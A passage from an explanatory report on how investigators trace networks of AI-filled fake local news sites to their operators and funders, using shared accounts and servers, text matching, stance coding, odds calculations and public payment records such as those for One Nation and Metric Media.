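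Page design, bylines and legal pages then supported the technical links. Sites that claimed no connection had nearly identical layouts, and the same bylines appeared on stories about unrelated subjects in different states. Many privacy policies named Locality Labs, Timpone's company, including those of sites whose "About" pages mentioned no affiliation. Mexico Business Daily did not link to its policy from the home page. None of these signs would be conclusive alone, and a site without them may still belong to a network, since CopyCop's operators almost always used a different template for each site.

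These links are strong evidence that one technical operation served all the sites. They are weaker evidence of common ownership, because a supplier's customers can share its servers and accounts. Timpone's reply suggests that arrangement, since he described LGIS as a start-up for which Locality Labs turned public records into news. According to an election complaint that regulators dismissed in 2019, LGIS also hired Locality Labs to prepare content but kept full editorial control.

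### NELA-PS: 1,072 outlets on 16 addresses

Horne, of the University of Tennessee, and Gruppi, of Villanova University, later measured the overlap on a larger scale, starting from the Tow Center's list (*NELA-PS*, 2024). Their software collected 7.9 million articles from 1,093 pink slime outlets between March 2021 and January 2024. On 9 January 2024 they looked up the IP addresses of the 1,072 outlets that still existed and found only 16 distinct addresses, an average of 67 outlets each.

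| Network | Outlets in the dataset | IP addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Metric Media | 967 | 5 |
| Metro Business Network | 51 | 1 |
| LGIS | 35 | 1 |
| Local News Network | 15 | 5 |
| Record | 12 | 1 |
| American Catholic Tribune | 6 | 1 |
| Franklin Archer | 3 | 3 |
| Locality Labs | 3 | 2 |
| Parent organisation's own site | 1 | 1 |

The addresses in the right-hand column add up to 20, but only 16 are different, so some of the supposedly separate networks must share a server.

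The result confirms the Tow Center's findings but is not independent of them, because the researchers began with outlets already assigned to these networks. The dataset replaces each address with a code, so other researchers cannot use it to check which unrelated sites are on the same server. The researchers looked up the addresses on a single day, after the collection had ended, so some outlets may have used other servers earlier.

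### Searching thousands of sites for shared accounts

The Tow Center followed links outwards from one site. Researchers can also collect the IDs of a very large number of sites and use software to find the groups. Papadogiannakis and colleagues (2022) draw a graph in which each site is a point and a line joins any two sites that share an ID. Each shared ID adds 1/n to the strength of the line, where n is the number of IDs of that type found on more than one site. An algorithm then looks for groups of sites with many strong lines between them.

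This strength does not depend on how many sites carry the ID, so a match on Blogger's ID would count as much as a match on a private one. The researchers therefore removed intermediaries such as Blogger in a separate step and kept only the strongest 5 per cent of the lines. They found 2,369 groups with about 11,000 sites in total, and 61 per cent of the groups were pairs. By visiting sites, they confirmed a common legal owner for 112 groups. One of these consisted of over 140 musicians' websites belonging to subsidiaries of Warner Music Group.

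Their 2023 study used the same kind of graph, now with 114,500 sites, to find out what else the owners of fake news sites run. It counted only IDs that appeared on 2 to 50 sites, and found 108 clusters that each contained at least one fake news site. These clusters had 883 sites altogether, of which only about 30 per cent were news sites. The rest covered entertainment, business, politics and other subjects.

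When the algorithm then merged neighbouring clusters, the total grew from 883 sites to 4,590. Papadogiannakis and colleagues attribute this growth to advertising intermediaries that link unrelated sites, and they used only the smaller clusters. However, the limit of 50 sites per ID would exclude an ID that a single operator had put on several hundred political sites. It would also have excluded the New Relic ID in the Tow Center's investigation, which appeared on 138 sites.

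Sites with the same owner can differ in reliability. One cluster contained both the Daily Caller, a conservative site on the fake news list, and Check Your Fact, its accredited fact-checking site. The researchers identified owners from the sites' copyright notices and privacy policies, a method that fails when operators hide their ownership.

The Slovak study by Mintal and colleagues shows that the method may find little in a small country. They took Slovak-language sites from a media watchdog's list of untrustworthy websites and searched for others with the same Google Analytics or AdSense ID.

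| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites examined | 46 | 65 |
| Sites with a Google ID | 39 | 44 |
| Sites linked to any other site | 14 | 12 |
| Networks found | 11 | 11 |
| Average network size | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Ten of the networks found in 2019 were previously unknown. But in 2021, the 12 listed sites were spread over 11 networks, so only one network can have contained two of them. Most of the links led to sites that were not on the list, such as those of a local charity, an underwear shop and a matchmaking service. The researchers concluded that mostly unconnected people inside the country run Slovakia's untrustworthy sites.

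Their software also reads IDs from archived versions of a page, which matters because operators can delete them. Between the two waves, the websites of a well-known actor and a well-known singer both dropped the ID that had linked them to a listed site. These deletions do not show that either was hiding anything. The actor's site shared its ID with a site promoted by a manager at an IT company, and the researchers acknowledge that the company may just have provided services to both sites.

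Matching sites by shared Google IDs has four limits. Some sites use neither Google service, and in 2021 these were almost a third of the sample. A determined publisher can get round the one-account rule. The databases that the software searches have not indexed every site. Relatives, business partners and shell companies may also run connected sites without sharing any ID.

### Matching the text

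Copied articles can link sites that share no account or server. The usual method splits each article into overlapping sequences of words. With three-word sequences, "the council approved the new budget on Tuesday" gives "the council approved", "council approved the" and so on, six in all. The score, called Jaccard similarity, is the number of sequences that both articles contain divided by the number of distinct sequences in either:

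J = shared / (first + second − shared)

If one article has 200 distinct sequences, another has 180, and they share 120, then J = 120 / (200 + 180 − 120) = 120/260, or about 0.46. Identical articles score 1, and articles with no sequence in common score 0.

Rewriting lowers the score quickly, even when the facts stay the same. Suppose a model turns the sentence above into "councillors voted on Tuesday to pass the new budget". The new sentence has seven sequences, but only "the new budget" also appears in the original, so J is 1/12, or about 0.08.

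Longer sequences are even less likely to survive rewording, because one changed word breaks every sequence that contains it. If each word of an article has a 90 per cent chance of staying in place after a rewrite, a five-word sequence has a 0.9⁵, or 0.59, chance of surviving. For two articles of equal length, J is then 0.59 / (2 − 0.59), about 0.42. If 80 per cent of the words survive, J falls to 0.20, and at 50 per cent it is below 0.02. An operator who has a model reword the same story for each site can therefore avoid this test almost completely. Some operators do not do this, and nearly one in ten of the French CopyCop articles still shared over half its sentences with another.

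Horne and Gruppi compared pairs of articles using a method that ignores word order. It counts the words in each article and gives less weight to those that occur in many articles. It calculates the cosine between the two articles' lists of weights, which is 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. When a pair scored above 0.85, they treated the later article as a copy of the earlier one. Reordering sentences does not affect the score, but replacing words with synonyms does.

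Their results show that copying can easily suggest a false connection between sites. The pink slime outlets copied heavily from each other, even across the named networks. But over three five-month periods they also copied 12,447 articles from the Associated Press, a news agency, and 36,063 from genuine local newspapers. On the researchers' graph, the agency connected the pink slime outlets to the local newspapers, although it runs neither group.

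Comparing articles by meaning catches rewrites better than comparing their wording. A language model can convert each article into a long list of numbers, so that texts about the same thing get similar lists, and the cosine between two lists measures how close the articles are in meaning. But articles by two reporters who independently covered the same council meeting will also get similar lists, so a threshold low enough to catch rewrites will also count those articles as copies.

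The more articles investigators compare, the more false matches they get. Checking 1,000 articles from one site against 1,000 from another means comparing a million pairs. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 passes the similarity threshold, there will be 100 false matches. Investigators therefore need to run the same comparison on sites known to be unconnected, and count only the matches above that baseline. The most convincing matches share something that independent reporters would be very unlikely to produce, such as the same invented quotation or the same wrong date.

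### Five sites and a stranger

Suppose an investigator is examining five sites that claim to be local newspapers, A to E, and a search for shared markers turns up a sixth site, F.

| Marker | Sites that have it | Other sites on the web that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising account | A, B, C | none |
| Analytics account | C, D | none |
| Certificate listing two domains | D, E | none |
| Reporter with the same stolen portrait | A, E | none |
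| Second advertising account | E, F | 1,900 |

Sites A, B and C share an advertising account. An analytics account connects C to D, a certificate connects D to E, and the fake reporter connects E to A, so the five sites form a loop. If the certificate turned out to belong to a hosting company, D would still be connected through the analytics account and E through the reporter. B's place in the network is less certain because its only connection is the advertising account, although that is the strongest kind of connection.

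If the investigator accepts every link, site F joins the network. If F belongs to a genuine family-owned chain of 40 newspapers that share their own advertising account, the whole chain joins too, and the report attributes 45 sites to one operator when the evidence supports five. The second account also appears on 1,900 other sites, which shows that it belongs to an ad-management firm, so the investigator should reject that link.

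Ignoring IDs that appear on many sites would not prevent every such mistake. If a freelance designer had left the same analytics code on E and F, it would appear on only those two sites and look like strong evidence. The investigator has to check whether F shares anything else with the other four, and then ask F's owner about the code.

### The Ashland Daily Tidings

A site's claims about its owner also need checking. The Ashland Daily Tidings, an Oregon newspaper founded in 1876, closed in 2023, but its website later reappeared with articles that seemed to be AI-written. Van Wing (2024) reports in *Southern Oregon newspaper taken over by AI* that none of the site's eight listed contributors was a reporter working in southern Oregon. The site also copied stories by journalists at the public broadcaster OPB, changing the sentences slightly.

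The Daily Tidings site listed Difference Media as its owner since 2021. A father and son in Texas had founded that company to promote Christian music. According to the Daily Astorian's *AI slop invades Oregon's local journalism* (2024), a company official told OPB that they did not know of the Daily Tidings and that the company owned no newspapers. The 2021 date also conflicted with the paper's history, since its previous owner did not close its publisher until 2023. OPB wrote to the site through its contact form and news desk address and received no reply. If another site had also listed Difference Media as its owner, the shared claim might have linked the two sites to each other, but not to the company.

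### The South Florida Standard

Journalists at the news outlet Florida Trib and the podcast Question Everything had more success investigating the South Florida Standard in 2026. Its editor, Sofia Delgado, supposedly a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah, did not exist, and neither did her reporters. Much of the content seemed to be AI rewrites of articles from the website Florida Politics. Question Everything noted that the site had no obvious political agenda and no ads or subscriptions, so there was no payment account to trace.

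WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (2026) republished the Florida Trib's investigation, for which journalists asked Casey Frechette to examine the site's code. Frechette teaches journalism at the University of South Florida and has worked in web development for twenty years. He found that the Charleston Sentinel in South Carolina and the San Francisco Download, a technology site, came from the same source code. The news sites' code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia firm that helps clients bury unwanted search results. Its founder, Drew Chapin, had pleaded guilty to defrauding investors in a previous start-up.

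Frechette said he was "99% confident" that one operator managed the sites. The figure is his expert judgement, not a calculated probability. Shared source code could come from a template that many people buy, but the links to one firm and an overlapping list of fake reporters make that explanation unlikely.

The people running the site at first would not identify themselves by email. They said that the Standard had no corporate owner, that they planned to raise its search ranking and then sell it, and that they had not meant to plagiarise. They then removed the staff biographies and took the site offline, but the Internet Archive had kept copies. When a reporter later questioned Chapin directly, he acknowledged responsibility. He called the site a six-month experiment and said he had set up 17 such sites, with more than 3,500 pages and 44,000 visitors, but he would not provide a full list.

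Archived pages show that at least one of the sites dates back to 2023, so the project had lasted much longer than the six months the administrators claimed. The journalists also found at least nine reporters' names across three of the sites that matched people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy, although the administrators had said that AI generated the names at random and that any resemblance to real people was a coincidence. At times in 2023, every reporter on the San Francisco Download's home page had the name of someone convicted of fraud, and one of those names was Chapin's.

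That list is not plausibly a coincidence. The names fit Chapin's line of work, because an article by a "reporter" with a client's name could compete in search results with news about the client's conviction. This explanation is an inference, since Chapin would neither confirm nor deny any client relationship. Kevin DeLuca, a Yale professor who studies pink slime, told the journalists that such sites have "obvious political uses", because a campaign could pay to place an article on them. The investigation did not report that any campaign had done so.

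## Does a uniform political line show that a network has a funder?

A uniform political line is usually weak evidence of a hidden funder, because sites can agree for many other reasons. It becomes strong evidence only when almost nobody would arrive at the same combination of positions independently. People still argue from it because anyone can read the articles, while shared servers and accounts may lead to an operator but rarely to whoever pays the operator.

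A political line is the set of positions that a site or network takes across issues and candidates. The argument from a shared line to a funder has five steps:

1. The sites agree with each other across many issues and candidates.
2. Independent outlets would not agree so widely.
3. Therefore one person or organisation directs the sites.
4. The positions match the interests of a particular party, company or campaign.
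5. Therefore that party, company or campaign pays for the sites.

The last step can fail even if the other four are sound, because an operator who believes in a cause may promote it with their own money.

### Measuring a political line

To check whether sites really agree, an investigator lists issues and candidates in advance and records whether each article is favourable, hostile or neutral towards them. The targets have to be specific. "Education" is only a subject, whereas an article can be for or against school vouchers. For each site and target, the stance score is

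stance = (favourable − hostile) / all articles about the target

If 14 of a site's 20 articles about a candidate are favourable, 2 are hostile and 4 are neutral, its score is (14 − 2)/20, or 0.6. Scores run from −1 (every article hostile) to 1 (every article favourable). The table shows invented scores for three suspect sites and two real local newspapers.

| Target | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
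|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School vouchers | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Democratic Senate candidate | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| New wind farm | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Larger police budget | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Local hospital merger | no articles | no articles | no articles | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The three sites' scores are all far from zero and never differ by more than 0.1. The two newspapers' scores differ by as much as 0.5 and stay close to zero, because most local news takes no side. The missing hospital articles are also informative, since a real newspaper in that town would probably cover the merger.

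The count should include each story only once. The 850 copies of one automated Metric Media story in 2020, for example, came from a single editorial decision. The coders should not know which site an article comes from, and the comparison newspapers should cover the same towns in the same months. Otherwise, differences in the table may only reflect that the sites are in conservative counties or that an election was near.

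Software can do this on a larger scale than human coders can. Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, collected 29 million articles from 4,076 news sites between January 2022 and July 2023. They cut the articles into passages of up to 100 words and grouped passages with similar meanings into 146,212 stories. They then used a language model to label passages as for, against or neutral towards a topic. They used the NETINF algorithm to estimate which sites copied from which, based on the order in which sites published each story.

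This identified a group of right-leaning sites that posed as local news and all belonged to Metric Media. The Tow Center had described that network years earlier, so the result is a good test of the method. But NETINF assumes that each site took a story from exactly one other site in the data. If two sites both rewrite a press release from somewhere else, one can appear to have copied the other.

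Asking a chatbot whether an article is left-wing or right-wing works much less well. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models label 12,000 news articles, split evenly between left, centre and right. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the reference label 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The commercial models chose "centre" too often, so an investigator who relied on them would probably make a partisan network look more like an ordinary newspaper than it is. The reference labels are coarse, and the researchers do not treat them as the truth.

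### What Metric Media published

*Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, published in 2026, is the most recent study of Metric Media's content, and it did not measure stance. For the study, AJ Cordeiro of Toronto Metropolitan University collected about 7,500 items, dated July 2019 to January 2024, from the news feeds of more than 1,000 sites in the network. Each item consists of a headline, a date and a summary or first paragraph.

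Cordeiro scored the emotional tone of each summary with TextBlob, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms. About 62 per cent of the items were neutral, 27 per cent positive and 11 per cent negative. A clustering algorithm sorted the items by vocabulary into five groups, which Cordeiro labelled demographic change, religion and culture, local government and crime, the economy, and education. Because conservative politicians have campaigned on all five subjects, Cordeiro concludes that a central conservative agenda guides the coverage.

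The evidence supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that a few themes recur across a very large network, as one would expect if one company produces the articles, but not which side the articles take. A neutral item such as "School board approves voucher programme" could come from a site that supports vouchers or one that opposes them. The sample also averages only seven or eight items per site over four and a half years, too few to compare individual sites.

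The study has no comparison group either, and real local newspapers also write about crime, schools, churches and petrol prices. Some of the themes may reflect which stories are easy to automate. The demographic group's main words were "county, population, census, age, increase", which suggests articles made from census tables. Cordeiro interprets the neutral items as camouflage and the negative ones as targeted propaganda, so almost any mixture of tones would have fitted the theory.

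Timing is a more promising clue. Cordeiro also collected 7,510 Facebook posts from the network's pages and found that posting peaked in October and November 2020 and in the autumn of 2022, when the posts were also more political. But real newspapers also write more about politics before elections, and Cordeiro does not report by how much the network exceeded them. Payment records, rather than the network's choice of topics, are the firmest evidence of who funds Metric Media.

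### Why separate sites can agree

The argument's second step, that independent outlets would not agree so widely, is false for broad political positions. In the data Hanley and colleagues analysed, the 2,061 reliable news sites generally leaned left and supported Ukraine, while the 1,003 unreliable ones were the furthest right and the most hostile to Ukraine, though nobody directs all the sites in either group. Agreement is suspicious only if it is much closer than this or covers questions on which people with the same general outlook disagree.

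**Shared copy.** Sites that buy from one news agency, or print the same press releases, will take the same positions without any contact. The pink slime outlets that Horne and Gruppi studied copied thousands of Associated Press stories. An investigator can remove the shared text and code what remains. But choosing what to copy is an editorial decision. If 40 sites print every press release from one party's senators and none from the other's, they have a political line even though they wrote none of the text.

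Outlets can also drift in the same political direction because they have similar surroundings. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) found that higher Fox News viewership made local newspapers' slant more Republican, even in articles about local subjects. To measure the effect, it used the channel's position in the cable line-up, which influences how many people watch it but should have little to do with the local newspaper. Dozens of newspapers can therefore move to the right together without anyone telling them to.

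An owner can impose a political line without outside money. Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owns or operates 185 American television stations, has required its stations to run particular segments and read out the same script. *Does Local News Stay Local?* (Wanner, Hager and Field, 2025) compared the captions of YouTube videos from eight local stations before and after Sinclair bought them. The distinctive words included "snow", "school" and "downtown" before the purchase, and "president", "government" and "federal" afterwards.

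Part of that change could be due to the approaching 2016 election, because Sinclair owned more of the stations as it drew nearer. But in 2015, the stations Sinclair already owned covered the national election more than the stations it had not yet bought did in 2016. The study shows a shift towards national politics but is less clear about its partisan direction, although the researchers cite earlier work that found a move to the right. Sinclair owns its stations openly, and its preferences are enough to explain the shared script. Brian Timpone, who described himself as a biased Republican, might likewise have slanted his sites without being paid to, although the network did receive outside money.

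**The language model's slant.** If one operator rewrites all its articles with one model, any habitual slant in that model will appear on every site. Studies disagree about which way models lean:

- *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles and measured the slant of their summaries. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 produced 63 and 66 per cent right-leaning text. Small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 produced 44 to 54 per cent left-leaning text, and the Llama 3 models leaned moderately to the right.
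- *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies that found a left-leaning tendency, including one in which models favoured the Democrats when they summarised polarising news. It also cites work in which the direction depended on the topic.
- Kennedy and colleagues found a drift to the centre in summaries as well as in labels.

The studies tested different models with different instructions and scored slant with different tools. Kennedy and colleagues used a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge all the summaries. Its labels for the 12,000 articles agreed poorly with the reference labels (kappa of 0.205). It may have called some partisan summaries centrist.

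A model's tendencies could therefore give a network a mild slant that nobody chose, but they are unlikely to explain an extreme one. Even with the most slanted Gemma model, about a third of the summaries fell outside the right-leaning group. If 95 per cent of a network's political articles favour one side, the operator probably selected slanted sources or gave the model political instructions, as CopyCop's operators did.

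Instructing a model to take a political side does not always work either. When Kennedy and colleagues asked models for left-leaning summaries, Gemini classified 95 per cent of Grok 4's summaries and 85 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's as left-leaning, but only 12 per cent of Qwen 3's. For right-leaning summaries the figures were 83, 61 and 7 per cent. If a site runs on a small downloadable model and still takes a hard line, that line may come mainly from the articles it copies.

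An investigator can test the model explanation by having several likely models rewrite the same articles a site rewrote, under a neutral instruction, and coding the results for slant. If the slant appears in these versions too, it came from the sources or the model. If it appears only on the site, someone probably asked for it. The model explanation can't explain narrow targets, because no general slant would make 40 sites attack the same candidate for county commissioner.

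### Commercial networks as control cases

Four recent networks show that an operator can make many publications highly uniform without any visible political purpose. Each network used AI to fill its publications, and journalists investigated who was behind it.

| Network | Size | What its publications share | Political content | Income or backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prism News | about 200 sites | about 40 AI "reporters" | mostly not partisan | venture capital |
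| Good Daily | newsletters in 355 towns | identical testimonials and "about" text | summaries of local news | advertising and donations |
| Nexcom Media | 59 sites | page design and, until July 2026, invented authors | a few sites, on opposing sides | investors in Texas, no revenue yet |
| Brown Brothers Media | 50 million page views a month, by its own account | variations on the same stories | mostly lifestyle, hobby and business sites | mainly display advertising |

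Prism News, a four-person start-up in Tel Aviv that launched in May 2026, has funders but no evident political line. Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* reports that its content generally avoids the hyper-partisan material common in American pink slime. Prism credited reporting on a measles outbreak to an invented reporter with a PhD, "Dr. Elena Rodriguez". The newsletter also found that Prism had published the name of an underage abuse victim, which the public radio station that broke the story had withheld. Prism removed the name after the station complained.

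Daniel Koren, the company's head of growth partnerships, denied that Prism copies and republishes articles. He said its system gathers facts from several independent sources and writes an article from scratch. He also said a clickable "AI" mark beside each persona's name leads to an explanation. Spin Class confirmed the marks are on the sites but saw no such disclosure on Prism's social media accounts. Koren said the company corrects errors when it learns of them and builds each fix into the system. He did not explain how the victim's name got into the article.

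Good Daily is an even clearer example of a network that is uniform but not political. Its newsletters had separate domains and names, such as Daily Bentonville and Good Day Fort Collins, but the same seven reader testimonials and the same mission statement. Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, found the operator by donating $5 to one newsletter and tracing the charge to a web domain and its owner, according to KUNC's *Two Colorado cities are targets of AI-generated newsletters from NYC* (2025). Deck's follow-up, *The nearly full list of Good Daily's AI-generated local newsletters* (2025), lists 337 editions in 47 states. The founder, Matthew Henderson, had confirmed a total of 355.

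Henderson told Deck that he wanted to automate everything he could without lowering the quality for readers, and that his newsletters helped local publishers by sending them traffic. Rodney Gibbs of the National Trust for Local News, whose newspapers Good Daily regularly summarised, bluntly rejected the claim that the newsletters helped. In 2025 a newsletter company, 6AM City, announced that it had bought Good Daily and made Henderson its vice-president of engineering. In *What 10 Years in Local Media Taught Us About Scaling*, 6AM City presents its newsletters as a break from "sensationalism, crime, and politics". Hundreds of newsletters may therefore all avoid politics because their owner thinks doing so is better for business.

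Nexcom Media published political material from opposing sides. When a reporter for The Austin Chronicle reviewed its network in July 2026, she found a site supporting abortion rights that reused articles from Ms. Magazine and HuffPost Women. Another site, for conservative evangelicals, had copied a piece about tracking abortion drugs in wastewater. Averaging the two sites' stances would give a score near zero even though each takes a side, so researchers have to score each site before describing the network as a whole. Federal and Texas records showed no campaign donations by the three listed founders.

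Nexcom told the reporter that it had no revenue, that its only investors were in Texas and that it might later charge AI companies whose software reads its pages. The day after she sent her questions, every site had a new design, the invented author pages were gone and the Austin site called itself "AI-assisted". The company said its review had begun before her inquiry. Talia Stroud, a journalism professor at the University of Texas, warned that politics could appear later, once such sites have readers and an archive. Nexcom can therefore serve as a control case only for the dates on which someone checked its sites.

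Sites may also resemble each other because they are trying to attract the same readers. Brown Brothers Media, for example, filled the news sites it bought with thousands of AI-generated articles a month to draw traffic from Google and other platforms, according to Harrison Dupré and Christian's *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (2026). Harrison Dupré and Christian later reported that several of these sites, including VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily, ran many slightly different versions of the same story under long, emotional headlines. The most likely reason is that Google kept promoting those stories.

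Brown Brothers Media gives a different account in its *Editorial Guidelines* (2026), which say that human editors approve everything before publication, that pen names stand for real contributors, and that the company's money comes mainly from display advertising, not from the subjects of its coverage. But the investigation found fake authors with fraudulent credentials. According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, the company admitted to varying degrees of AI assistance, and much of its content disappeared while the journalists were asking questions.

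These four networks show that a single operator, invented reporters and near-identical content are not evidence of a political funder. They are less useful for judging a network with a consistent political line, because none of the four had one. They also cannot show what proportion of all networks are commercial, because journalists chose them for looking odd.

### Working out the odds

A match between a network's positions and an interest group's is stronger evidence of funding if it would rarely occur without funding. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain group funds a network. The odds, which are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it does not, are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Suppose also that the sites' positions would match the group's with probability 0.6 if it funds them and 0.05 if it does not. The match is then 0.6/0.05, or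 12, times as likely if the group funds the network. Multiplying the odds by 12 gives 12 to 9, which is a probability of 12/21, or about 57 per cent.

The match makes funding more likely than not, but the accusation still has a 43 per cent chance of being wrong. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, since the same match gives 11 per cent if we start from 1 per cent and 84 per cent if we start from 30. For AI content farms in general, 10 per cent is a reasonable start, because NewsGuard tied about 12 per cent of its March 2026 list to the Russian operation Storm-1516. Counting other political operators would raise that figure, but the figure for any one named funder would have to be lower.

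The main concern is the 0.05, which should be the share of independent comparison sites that hold the same positions. It can be much too low when the positions usually go together. If outlets chose sides on ten two-sided issues by tossing a coin for each, the chance of matching a conservative group on all ten would be 1 in 1,024. But if half of all outlets are conservative, and each of these takes the usual conservative side on each issue with probability 0.9, the chance of a full match is 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or 17 per cent. Agreement on all ten issues is then little more evidence of a shared funder than the fact that the site is conservative.

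Even correctly guessing which party a site supports does not identify who pays for it. In April 2022, the conservative magazine National Review attacked a site called the Sentinel as a "left-wing propaganda site" with the name of a small-town newspaper. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *One super PAC's curious reliance on a short-lived, lavishly funded quasi-news site*, the listed publisher was a company formed two months earlier whose only named officer was a registered agent, a service that receives official mail. The articles showed which side the site was on, but many people and committees pay to help that side.

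An odd mix of positions is far more informative than a party line. Suppose a network supports online betting, opposes stricter staffing rules for nursing homes and praises one Democratic mayor, and a public relations firm lists a betting company, a nursing home chain and that mayor as clients. No party platform combines these positions. If one of 200 comparable independent sites holds all three, the chance of an accidental match is about 0.005. The firm might not place every client's message on the sites, so assume the chance of a match is only 0.3 if it is behind them. A match is still 60 times as likely if the firm is behind the sites as if it is not, which raises the probability that it is from 10 to 87 per cent.

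That figure is based on a single matching site out of 200. If the true rate of accidental matches were three times as high, the probability would be 69 per cent. A client may also have hired the firm without knowing that the sites existed. The topic mix of The Wire by Acutus, an AI-written news site, is a real example of this type of evidence. Another is the use of convicted fraudsters' names for invented reporters on Drew Chapin's sites, though Chapin would not say whether any of the fraudsters were clients.

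This kind of evidence is much weaker if investigators look for the funder after reading the articles. Suppose they compare the network's positions with those of 20 interest groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of matching by accident. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, even if none of them funds the network. If one of the 20 does fund it, the chance of at least one match is 85 per cent, so finding a match hardly changes the odds that the funder is among them.

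| Evidence | Chance if funded | Chance if not | Ratio | Probability of funding, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a group named in advance | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 57% |
| Ten positions typical of one party | 0.6 | 0.174 | 3.4 | 28% |
| Odd mix that fits a client list | 0.3 | 0.005 | 60 | 87% |
| A match with any of 20 groups | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 13% |

An investigator can divide the articles in two, use the first half to form a suspicion about a particular group, write down the positions that group would want, and then check them against the second half. This avoids testing the suspicion on the same articles that prompted it, but it does not solve the problem that some positions tend to go together.

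Changes over time can provide a better test. The Sinclair study is a good example because it compared the same stations before and after a known date. If a public record gives the dates of a firm's contract with a client, an investigator can check whether the network's coverage changed on those dates. A slant that came from the owner's convictions or the AI model would not normally start and end with the contract.

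## Which records name the people who pay?

Five kinds of public record can show who pays for a network: advertising libraries, campaign finance reports, nonprofit tax returns, company registrations and foreign-agent filings. These records often identify only an organisation, not the people behind it, and some of the most useful are published long after the election. Even so, a payment record is much better evidence of who funds a network than the political views its sites promote.

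| Record | What it lists | When it appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Ad Library (Facebook and Instagram) | The advertiser's name, with ranges for spending and views | While the ads run | Who gave the advertiser the money |
| Campaign finance reports | A committee's donors and its payments, with payee and purpose | During the campaign | Groups that need not report, and what "consulting" bought |
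| Nonprofit tax returns (Form 990) | Total revenue, grants and the best-paid contractors | One to two years later | The donors' names |
| Company registrations | Formation date, address and sometimes managers | When the company forms | Investors and customers |
| Foreign-agent filings | The foreign client, contracts and copies of published material | Days later for articles, every six months for accounts | Anyone who does not register |

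Someone who pays a site directly, without using a committee, a nonprofit or a foreign contract, may not appear in any of these records.

Most networks that journalists have traced this way are not known to use language models. Of the cases below, only the Israeli-funded Hanover Institute has articles that a detector has labelled as AI-written. The others are still useful because AI-written networks have to pay their bills in the same ways.

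### One Nation's six state sites

One Nation is a nonprofit that works with the Senate Leadership Fund, the Senate Republicans' super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but must report its donors. In the summer of 2026, *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*, an investigation by the newsletter Popular Information, tied at least six supposed news sites to One Nation, all in states with important Senate races. The sites were the Alaska Navigator, Maine Policy Updates, Ohio Pulse, Iowa Voice, Peach State Post and New Hampshire Daily.

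Meta's advertising disclosures linked the sites to One Nation by naming it as the payer for ads promoting them. The ads cost between $198,900 and $274,640 in total. The Maine site had been running since January, but most of the advertising for the others began in June.

A notice in small, faint type at the bottom of the Alaska Navigator's pages also identifies One Nation as its owner. Popular Information does not describe a similar notice on the other five sites. For those, the ads prove that One Nation paid for promotion, but its control of the sites is an inference. The inference is strong because some of the sites' articles repeat One Nation's television ads. On 30 July, for example, the Peach State Post wrongly suggested that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia opposed increasing the Child Tax Credit, and a One Nation ad made the same attack.

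The Alaska site called itself "independent news covering the Last Frontier". Its article of 10 June credited Senator Dan Sullivan, a Republican in a close race, with leading efforts against fentanyl trafficking. The only evidence was his vote for a bill that 84 senators supported and that he had co-sponsored about a week before it passed. One Nation's ad for the article called the bill new, although it had become law almost a year earlier. The Iowa site ran a story about what farmers say that did not quote or paraphrase any farmer.

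Popular Information did not show that AI had generated any of this content. The only sign of automation it found was in the source code of the Alaska site, where an article dated January 2026 had been added with FakerPress, a tool that fills websites with dummy content so that developers can test page designs. The site's domain dates only from 20 March, so the article cannot have appeared there in January. Popular Information pointed out that the early date makes the site look more established, but it could also be left over from building the site. Either way, it does not show that a language model wrote anything. Some of the other content was copied, including the full text of a story from the Atlanta television station 11Alive.

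One Nation did not immediately respond to Popular Information's request for comment.

### Where a nonprofit breaks the chain

One Nation is a non-profit organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. Such a group may take part in politics as long as that is not its primary activity, and it does not have to disclose its donors. The records therefore link the Alaska Navigator to One Nation but do not identify One Nation's donors.

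Suppose a donor gives such a nonprofit $1 million, and the nonprofit spends $200,000 on ads for its news sites and gives $800,000 to a super PAC. The ad library lists the nonprofit as the advertiser, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the nonprofit's tax return shows its revenue and spending. None of the three names the original donor. Even a leaked list of donors would not show whose money paid for the sites, because the nonprofit pools its donations.

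One Nation gave the Senate Leadership Fund over $70 million in the 2026 election cycle, more than 250 times the highest estimate of what it spent on ads for the six sites.

### The payments to Metric Media

The best-documented payments went to the Metric Media network. The Tow Center traced over $14 million paid to the network's companies in 2021 and 2022 (*The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2024). The researchers found about 25 transactions in campaign finance records and nonprofit tax returns.

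| Payer | Type | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric Media Foundation | nonprofit | about $4.8 million | publishing and distributing |
| Restoration of America | nonprofit | $4.6 million | research and consulting |
| Restoration PAC | committee | $1.78 million | production costs, consulting |
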